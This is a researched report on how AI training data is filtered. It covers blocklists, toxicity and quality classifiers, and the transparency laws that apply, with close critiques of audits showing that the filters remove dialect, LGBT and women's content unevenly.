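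The other answers are coarse as well. Providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being anything above 10 trillion tokens, so Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus ten times larger. Providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, but they do not have to report the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act training transparency* that no outside auditor checks the answers.

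Regulators can learn more than the public. Under the Act's Annex XI, the technical documentation that providers must give regulators on request has to cover cleaning and filtering methods, although many open-source models are exempt. Because that documentation stays confidential, the authorities could use it to hold a developer to account, but the people whose writing a filter removed could not.

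The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they declare and justify them. This exception comes close to defining documentation debt in law, and it largely excuses providers for it.

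Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every public summary of training content published by 12 January 2026 and found five. In their article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that four passed and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The best result went to Apertus, a model from a Swiss public consortium. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries by March.

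Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying until enforcement began, and perhaps did not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public text. Under either explanation, this would be secrecy rather than documentation debt. Small teams managed to complete the template, which also suggests secrecy, though a team with a simple corpus has less to reconstruct. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used its new powers in August 2026 to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

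California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of training data under twelve headings. Legislators weakened the part about filters. An earlier draft required "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires developers to state only "whether there was any", along with its intended purpose. A developer might comply by writing that it cleaned the data to improve quality. Orr found the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's lists broad categories, such as public internet sources and licensed datasets, and copyright holders can't learn from it whether their work is included.

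xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block even this requirement. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company's appeal was still pending at the end of October. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argued for more transparency because people need the information both as consumers and as citizens.

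The Foundation Model Transparency Index goes further on filters than the public part of either law, but companies can ignore it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. A company would gain three points for fully explaining its data processing, including its filters. Two more indicators cover whether an outside party has direct access to the data and whether the company describes the data well enough for someone else to replicate it.

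The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. Some of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. Training data was among the least disclosed topics. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that openness depends mostly on how much each company values it, rather than on industry-wide pressure.

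## How a word blocklist works and what one removed from a training corpus

Much of the public evidence on how word blocklists affect training text comes from C4, one of the few large training corpora whose discarded pages outsiders can read. Its word filter used a list that a stock-photo company had written for its search box.

### From a search box to a training corpus

In 2012, engineers at the stock image company Shutterstock published *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which they used to keep words out of the site's autocomplete suggestions. They wrote that they chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer is subjective and differs between cultures, and they invited anyone to add words. The list has over 400 words and versions in 28 languages.

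The list includes "sex", which makes sense for a search box. A customer who wants pictures about sex education can still type the whole phrase, so a needless block means typing a few more characters.

Google's engineers adopted the list in 2019, when they built C4 to train their model T5. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Colin Raffel and colleagues write that they removed "any page that contained any word" on the list. Their other cleaning rules were just as blunt. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, lines that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually mean program code. They were thinking about usefulness more than safety, and said they removed offensive language for the same reason as code and placeholder text, which was that it was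 unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind.

One of C4's creators later told Orr that the team had "general mixed feelings" about using a blocklist but considered a public one "the best bad option". The loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

The list's mistakes became much more harmful when it was moved from Shutterstock to C4. A false match at Shutterstock hides one suggestion of a few words, but in C4 it deletes a whole page, so the model never learns from any of it.

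The filter also affected T5's vocabulary. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out that the software splits "sex" into the tokens "s" and "ex" because the engineers derived the English part of the vocabulary from the filtered text, where the listed words are missing. Yet the filtering seems to have been incomplete. The Washington Post counted over 72,000 occurrences of "swastika" in C4, although Orr notes that the word is on the list. Since the list is open to additions, the engineers may have used a version without it. A record of the exact version would have shown whether they did.

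### Why long pages are more likely to match

Suppose that one word in every 50,000 of ordinary, harmless text happens to be on the list, perhaps as a man's nickname or the name of a bird. If these matches fall at random, a page of n words survives only when none of its words matches, so its chance of removal is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ.

| Length of page | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.2% |
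| 400 words | 0.8% |
| 5,000 words | 9.5% |
| 50,000 words | 63% |

The long pages in this example are no more offensive per word than the short ones, but they contain more words that could match the blocklist. A rule that removes a page for one listed word is therefore more likely to remove long documents, such as court judgments, research articles and books.

Real matches tend to cluster. A page that mentions a bird whose name contains a blocked word, for example, will probably mention it again. Clustering leaves more pages with no matches, so the table somewhat overstates the losses if the overall rate is one in 50,000, but the chance of removal still rises with length.

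The sizes of two versions of C4 allow a check. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that the corpus would have had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list. With it, C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list thus removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the ones that stayed averaged about 430. (The other cleaning rules removed far more, having already reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English text to those 198 billion.)

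Random harmless matches could produce a difference of this size. Before blocklist filtering, the average document had about 500 tokens. That would be the average if, for example, nine documents in ten had 300 tokens and the tenth had 2,300. If every token had the same small chance of matching the blocklist, a document's chance of removal would be roughly proportional to its length, and the removed documents in this example would average about 1,200 tokens.

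The totals do not prove that this happened, because erotic stories and angry discussion threads may also be longer than the average web page. A rate of one match in 50,000 would have removed only about 1% of the documents, so listed words must have been much more common than that. Somebody had to look at the removed pages to learn how many of those words were harmless, because document counts do not show it.

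### What the removed pages contained

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* drew a random sample of 100,000 removed documents. Software represented each document by its most distinctive words and sorted the sample into 50 groups of similar documents. Sixteen groups were largely sexual and together held 31% of the documents. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

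If the list's only purpose had been to remove pornography, its precision would have been around a third. But some of the groups in the remaining 69% consisted of hate speech. The groups are also coarse, so an erotic story might be placed among film reviews, or a sex-education page with the pornography. The 31% is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the removed text was sexual, and it doesn't measure how much of the removed text deserved removal.

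The researchers then looked at words for groups of people, using 22 search patterns for terms such as "Muslim", "women" and "lesbian". For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the word and removal,

log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ].

A word's score is zero if the blocklist removes pages containing that word at the same rate as pages in general, and positive if the rate is higher. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above terms for race and ethnicity. The sexual orientation terms included "heterosexual", so the list did not simply single out minorities.

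To find out what these pages were, the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay". They judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of those were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages were therefore the sort of material that the list is meant to catch. Pornographic sites use "lesbian" as a label for a type of video, which probably explains much of the word's high score. (With samples of 50, each percentage has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points.)

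The list removed pornography from C4 as well as ordinary writing about gay people. A model trained on the removed pages would have seen "lesbian" next to pornography even more often, and that association is also a representational harm. But if the samples are typical, between a fifth and a third of the removed pages were ordinary writing, some of it about gay people's lives, and a corpus may contain little such writing to begin with. The best measure of the damage would be the share of all inoffensive pages about lesbians that the list removed. The audit instead measured the share of removed pages that were inoffensive. A finding of 11 inoffensive pages in a sample of 50 is consistent with the list having removed a small part of such writing or most of it.

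### Removal by dialect

The audit's most widely cited result concerns varieties of English. The researchers used a model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues that estimates which of four varieties a text most resembles. They did not try to identify each author's race, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

| Variety assigned to the page | Share removed by the list | Share of the finished C4 |
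|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

A page classed as African American English was thus almost seven times as likely to be removed as one classed as White-aligned. The 42% is the removal rate for pages the detector classed as African American English, not for pages by Black authors. Blodgett's model was trained on 60 million tweets tagged with a location, combined with American census data on race and ethnicity. In practice, "African American English" here means text that resembles tweets from places where many Black people live. Web pages are usually longer and more carefully edited than tweets. The detector would probably class a Black journalist's article in standard English as White-aligned, and it might class a white fan's page of rap lyrics as African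 American English.

The 42% figure may also be partly circular. The list includes a respelling of the N-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. If that word was common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, the detector would count it as evidence of the dialect, and the list would then remove every page the detector had recognised by it. Running the detector again with all the listed words masked would test this. The overlap could still reflect a real loss, because if people who write in the dialect use these words in everyday conversation, the list did remove that conversation.

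C4 has about 255,000 pages classed as African American English, or 0.07% of the corpus (last column of the table). If the blocklist removed 42% of such pages, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, or 0.11% of 395 million. (These counts are rough, because the four removal rates imply an overall rate of about 6.3%, less than the 7.6% that follows from the document totals.) The list made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage must have other causes. Common Crawl may have collected few such pages. C4's language filter, which kept a page only if it assigned at least a 99% probability that the page was in English, may have dropped others, and the dialect detector may have missed some of those that remained.

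In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied the same list to five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 collection. They counted how many mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, would disappear if every sentence containing a match were removed. The losses would be 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people whom the researchers classed as post-colonial, by birthplace or ethnic minority, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. C4's rule removes whole pages, so it would cause larger losses.

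The five words that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Because every sentence in the test names a person, many of the matches on "dick" are probably men called Dick. If so, the gap between women and men would be even wider without that word. The researchers also looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions would be removed. They pooled the results of this list with those of another word list and three classifiers. Among the Western women in that pool, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the full sample.

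### Hard cases for word matching

Almost every report of a clinical trial contains the word "sex", because researchers give the age and sex of their patients. Under C4's rule, that one word removes the whole article. The rule also removes legal texts that mention sex discrimination. Orr's account of C4 gives examples of birds, plants and other creatures whose pages the list would remove. Tits, a family of garden birds, would probably be among them. In all these cases, the word matches the list but has a different meaning, which a person reading the sentence would recognise.

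Deleting the ambiguous entries would keep such pages in the corpus, but it would also let through explicit pages that contain no other listed word. Developers who want to catch every explicit page therefore leave the ambiguous entries in. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developer removed every document that contained a listed word, including "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. He chose broad coverage because he was further training an earlier model and wanted only high-quality text. He planned to refine the list and add other methods, such as automatic classification.

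A program that searches for a string of letters will find "ass" in "Massachusetts". Searching for whole words avoids this mistake but misses compounds written as one word and spellings in which an asterisk replaces a letter. People who want to get past a filter can easily write that way.

Quotation is harder to filter because the quoted word has its offensive sense, but the page may still be harmless. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples from a standard collection of news text, all containing words from commonly used blocklists. In one, a man "reportedly called her a 'terrorist' when they first met". Another is about whether gay people lack political power. In a third, the writer wishes rape on people and calls them animals. A word list treats all three alike. Histories of racism and victims' testimony have to repeat some of the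 abuse they document, so they contain many of the same words.

Even reading the whole page may not be enough to tell whether a reclaimed slur is offensive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* cites research in which the respelled N-word is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A web page seldom gives its writer's race, so two identical sentences could deserve different treatment. No program could tell them apart from the text alone, and human reviewers often couldn't either.

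A blocklist is worst at catching hatred expressed in polite words. Blocking the words in a remark like "Families like that lower the tone of the street" would remove most of the web. This explains how the blocklist could remove 42 billion tokens from C4 and still leave text from white supremacist sites, which auditors found, according to Orr.

Some of these failures are specific to Shutterstock's list, which is mainly sexual vocabulary. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and guardrails, classes it that way and tests it alongside a lexicon of slurs. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a slur lexicon, a refined version of one called HateBase. It would have removed less than 1% of the mentions in every group, but its matches were no easier to justify. The five most frequent were "slave", "blacks", "dykes", "of white" and "married to", the last of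 which could match a sentence about a politician's wife.

### Address lists and gentler word lists

A blocklist can also contain items other than offensive words, such as names or web addresses. A developer might list the names of private individuals to keep them out of a corpus, but the list would also match other people with the same names and would miss a page that identified a listed person only by job and town. A list of web addresses checks only a page's address and ignores its text.

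Two large English corpora have used lists of web addresses, instead of C4's word list, to filter out adult content. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus of five trillion tokens whose developers first checked every page against 4.6 million blocked domains. They wrote that they avoided word rules like C4's because such rules can easily remove medical and legal pages, and avoided classifiers because the C4 audit and a similar study had made them wary of adding further biases.

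They also kept some word matching, scoring each web address by the words in it, weighted by severity. They did not search for "ass" inside longer words, because it would match "Massachusetts", and did not reject an address for a single "dick". These precautions are much easier to take with an address of a few words than with a page of several thousand.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl collections using part of this procedure. Its co-authors include Raffel, who led the C4 paper, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote both the C4 audit and the stochastic parrots paper. The team tested C4's other cleaning rules by training small models on the filtered text, and kept nearly all of them. They did not test the bad-words list, so their experiments don't show whether it would have made the models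 better or worse.

With an address list, a page's length doesn't affect whether it is removed, and a hospital's page about sexual health stays in unless someone has listed the hospital. But a mistaken entry removes an entire site. RefinedWeb's developers found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites on widely used lists. One such list, UT1, was made for another purpose, as Shutterstock's was: it controls internet access in schools. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used its 3.7 million adult entries to identify adult pages. The list also covers sites where users can post adult material, including several social networks. Blocking a whole social network because of some of its posts may be reasonable for a school, but a developer who does so loses all the other posts from the training corpus.

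Address lists also miss hateful pages on sites that nobody has listed, and abusive comments on respectable ones. The *FineWeb Datasheet* acknowledges that "a significant number of documents" in the finished corpus could count as toxic or harmful. Replacing the word list with an address list thus kept more harmless pages but also let more harmful ones through, though nobody has published a count of either for the same set of pages.

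Developers can also require more than one listed word before removing a page. *WebCode2M* (2024), which presents a dataset of web pages for training models to write page code, removed a page only if it had more than 20 matches, since ordinary pages may contain a few. This protects long harmless pages. At the earlier example's rate of one match per 50,000 words, a page would need about a million words to reach 20. However, a 400-word pornographic page in which one word in 25 is on the list has only 16 matches and gets through. A limit on the share of listed words, rather than their number, would treat pages of different lengths more evenly.

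Another option is to remove the word and keep the text. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) introduced a corpus of old books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers replaced each discriminatory word on a list by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, with a placeholder. This makes sense for books, because removing every text with a match would have deleted a large part of the corpus. But a racist passage is still racist with a placeholder in it, and a model trained on it can learn the attitude without the word.

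Developers still use word lists when the target has a distinctive vocabulary, or when missing a document matters more than losing harmless ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to remove text depicting AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. The researchers aimed to catch all 230 examples they had labelled while removing less than 10% of the training data. The flagged text was mainly about science, software, biology and military or government topics, so achieving high recall meant losing a good deal of ordinary technical writing. A developer can reduce this loss by giving flagged documents a second check, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out dangerous biology with a list of 6,178 technical terms followed by a classifier.

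## Classifiers instead of word lists, and the biases they bring

A classifier can use the surrounding words to tell whether a word is an insult or the name of a garden bird. But it learns this from examples, and it also picks up any accidental patterns in them. Developers use two main kinds of classifier to filter training text. Toxicity filters look for rude, hateful or threatening language. Quality filters compare pages with a collection the developer admires, such as Wikipedia, and drop those that resemble it least.

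### Learning toxicity from labelled comments

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects comments, has people label each one as toxic or not, and trains a model to predict the labels. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe one they built at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Raters labelled 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. A toxic comment was one "likely to make you leave a discussion".

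Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share held throughout, then by Bayes' rule

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same calculation gives about 19% for "Muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". If a classifier can recognize only the word "gay" in a comment, it minimizes its loss by predicting a 58% chance of toxicity, much as a language model learns to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". With enough harmless examples, it could learn to use the rest of the sentence, but the comments contained too few.

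Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They tested the resulting classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting the names of groups into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything". The chance that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. When they added the same number of randomly chosen extracts instead, that chance fell to 94.6%, so the gain did not come just from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. However, the researchers wrote their list of 51 identity terms by hand, and any group they left out would get no extra examples.

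### Labels that penalise a dialect

A classifier can also penalise the way a group writes, even in text that names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that other researchers had found by searching for terms from HateBase, the slur lexicon. It wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English.

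Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Crowdworkers had labelled 77% of all the tweets offensive, and tweets in the dialect got that label more often than others. A classifier could therefore be accurate on the dialect by labelling nearly every tweet in it offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured Black writers.

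Sap and colleagues identified the dialect with the same detector the C4 audit used, so their result may be partly circular too. Their second test avoids that problem by using tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race. The classifier's average predicted probability of offence was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they did not verify.

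They traced part of the bias to the labels. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, they asked crowdworkers whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have answered no just to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how Black readers would have judged the tweets.

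These classifiers are old and small, and were not built to clean training corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three that developers have used that way, on the same Common Crawl samples they used to test Shutterstock's word list. Perspective, a Jigsaw service that Google used for its Gopher and Gemini models, flagged 459 of the sentences that mentioned people. Profanity-check, which was used to clean the Pile, flagged 2,155, and the classifier behind Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check's results matched only 35.8% of the Dolma classifier's. Two developers who both report "removing toxic text" may therefore have removed largely different text.

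The classifiers removed far fewer mentions of people than the word list did, but the relative gap between women and men was often wider. The word list was less than twice as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as one of a Western man. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of these women and 0.3% of those of the men. Profanity-check removed 0.89% and 0.21%, so it was about four times as likely to remove a mention of a woman. Perspective had the smallest relative gap, at 0.13% and 0.11%, but it also removed the least.

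### Quality filters and the text they resemble

Developers can build a quality filter without labeling harmful text, because the classifier only learns to tell a collection they admire from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. Their good examples were 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and their bad examples were 240 million words of Common Crawl.

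They then ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, whose locations they could match with census data. Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and a doubling of local home values added one point. These effects are modest, and together the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

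Subject matter had a much greater effect. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. A student's first-person review of the school canteen may therefore score badly even if it is very well written.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored below fan fiction. The filter measures how closely a text resembles the texts it was given as examples of quality, so a made-up news story that reads like a true one can score just as well.

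In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. They extracted each owner's occupation, interests and location from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their model text. The table shows whose pages each one favoured or penalised. If occupation had no effect on a filter, every figure would be about 10%.

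| Model text | Share of pages in the top-scoring tenth | Share of pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
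| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Occupations with less prestige tended to score slightly lower, but the filters did not always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them ranked individuals' pages above organisations' pages, even on the same subject, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its national income. A set of simple rules from Gopher removed 47% of the pages on women's fashion sites but only 19% of the pages on legal sites. Many of the low-scoring shop pages were lists of products that probably relied on pictures, so some of these removals may have done little harm to a language model.

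Filters meant to keep only English also had a geographical bias. One that the Pile's developers used was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with eastern Asia as one associated with northern Europe. Some of the removed pages included a Chinese translation, which can get a page removed even if its English is good. In others, the filter misclassified the names of people, products or places as another language. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in succession, so the combined losses could be larger, or the filters could remove some of the same pages.

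Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether two quality filters also remove toxic text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The one modelled on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than others, and the second raised their share of the text by about a quarter. Many of the flags were surely mistakes, and the samples covered only sentences that mention people listed in Wikidata. Even so, a developer can't assume that a quality filter will also make a corpus less toxic.

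### What developers report using

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data.

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Using only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Choosing web pages by a simple rule, such as upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
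| Toxicity classifier | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Word list or other rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| List of blocked web addresses | Falcon |
| People who help to choose or write the text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| The developer's own safety policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |
| None mentioned | Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and six others |

A developer may have used a filter that its report doesn't mention. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI document as an example of filtering explicit content, so GPT-4 may not belong in the last row. The "safety policy" category is also less specific than the others, because it means that the developers applied their own standards, which could involve any of the other methods.

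According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, developers took more interest in such filters after the stochastic parrots paper of 2021, but later shifted their effort to measures applied after pretraining. Most now publish neither the filtering programs nor the results. Gemma's developers report using rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", but don't specify which ones. Dolma's developers are an exception, since they checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

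### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci, Hardmeier and three other researchers published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which compares filters for training data with guardrails, the classifiers that check prompts and answers. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, extracted sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin, and ran seven systems on those sentences.

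Two of the four filters were word lists, Shutterstock's and the refined HateBase lexicon. The other two were Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a version of Google's BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from an academic safety benchmark.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two systems would reach by chance:

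κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of sentences on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Shutterstock's crude list of sexual words agreed with two modern guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (kappa of 0.50 with each), better than Llama-Guard did (0.34 or below). The list's kappa with Llama-Guard was 0.25, and MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. An explicit advertisement would set off both a word list and a guardrail, so this agreement doesn't mean that the guardrails work like word lists. Sentences in which a listed word is harmless, such as "sex" in a clinical trial, would be a better test.

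Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5 to 4.2%) as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. The paper counts these as harms that the filters missed. That is doubtful, because developers build guardrails to classify conversations, and these guardrails were given isolated sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them.

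The paper's main claim is that these systems disproportionately flag text about marginalised groups. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
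| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people and women considerably more often. The two learned filters showed little difference, so the word list was more biased than they were on this measure.

But according to the paper, these percentages come from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't describe ordinary web text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier samples, which weren't restricted this way, Shutterstock's list removed less than 5% of any group's mentions.

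Restricting the sample in this way can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the list flags 300 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. If the other filters flag another 300 sentences about A but only another 100 about B, the list will account for 300 of the 600 flagged sentences about A and 300 of the 400 about B. Its rates will be 50% and 75%, although it flagged the same share of all sentences about each group.

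The published figures don't quite fit the paper's description either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group should add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender people but only 77.3% for cisgender people. Either some of the cisgender sentences came from outside the flagged set or the figures contain an error, and either way the two columns may not be comparable.

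The finding about women has independent support because the list also removed more mentions of women in Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier samples. There is no such check for transgender people. Pornographic sites may use transgender terms as labels, as they do "lesbian", which would raise the rates for both the list and the guardrails. The table can't distinguish this effect from a tendency to flag harmless sentences about transgender people.

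The most extreme rates were for Central America. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind these rates, only that all seventeen world regions together had 9,975 and that each region it analysed had at least 50. Central America must have had at least 400, because HateBase flagged 0.2% of its sentences, and even one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more.

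Four hundred sentences could still come from a few pages. When a word list flags nearly everything about a region, the flagged sentences more likely come from one site's repeated text, such as a pornographic menu of nationalities, than from hundreds of independent pages about Honduras or Panama. Until someone counts the documents, the figures are poor evidence that filters remove text about Central Americans from training data.

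In the last part of the audit, two linguistics students on an internship read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove the document each came from. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Often they wanted to keep a document for its practical information. For example, one sentence described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. Dolma's classifier was the only filter that flagged it.

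The 11.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much filtered text deserves removal, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be borderline. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of removing each text against the harm of keeping it, which may have led the students to keep more. In the C4 audit, which used random samples, readers judged only a minority of the removed pages inoffensive.

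The two students also disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but because both kept most of them, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.46. Their reasons could conflict. In the study's examples, an advertisement for webcam performers should be removed because it sexualised the women, but one for call girls in Hyderabad should be kept because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The researchers call this annotation a first pass and want a larger, more varied group of readers.

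### Restoring the balance after filtering

A developer can correct some of a filter's bias without changing the filter, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The company set the threshold for high recall, and the filters removed roughly 5% of the images, most of them harmless.

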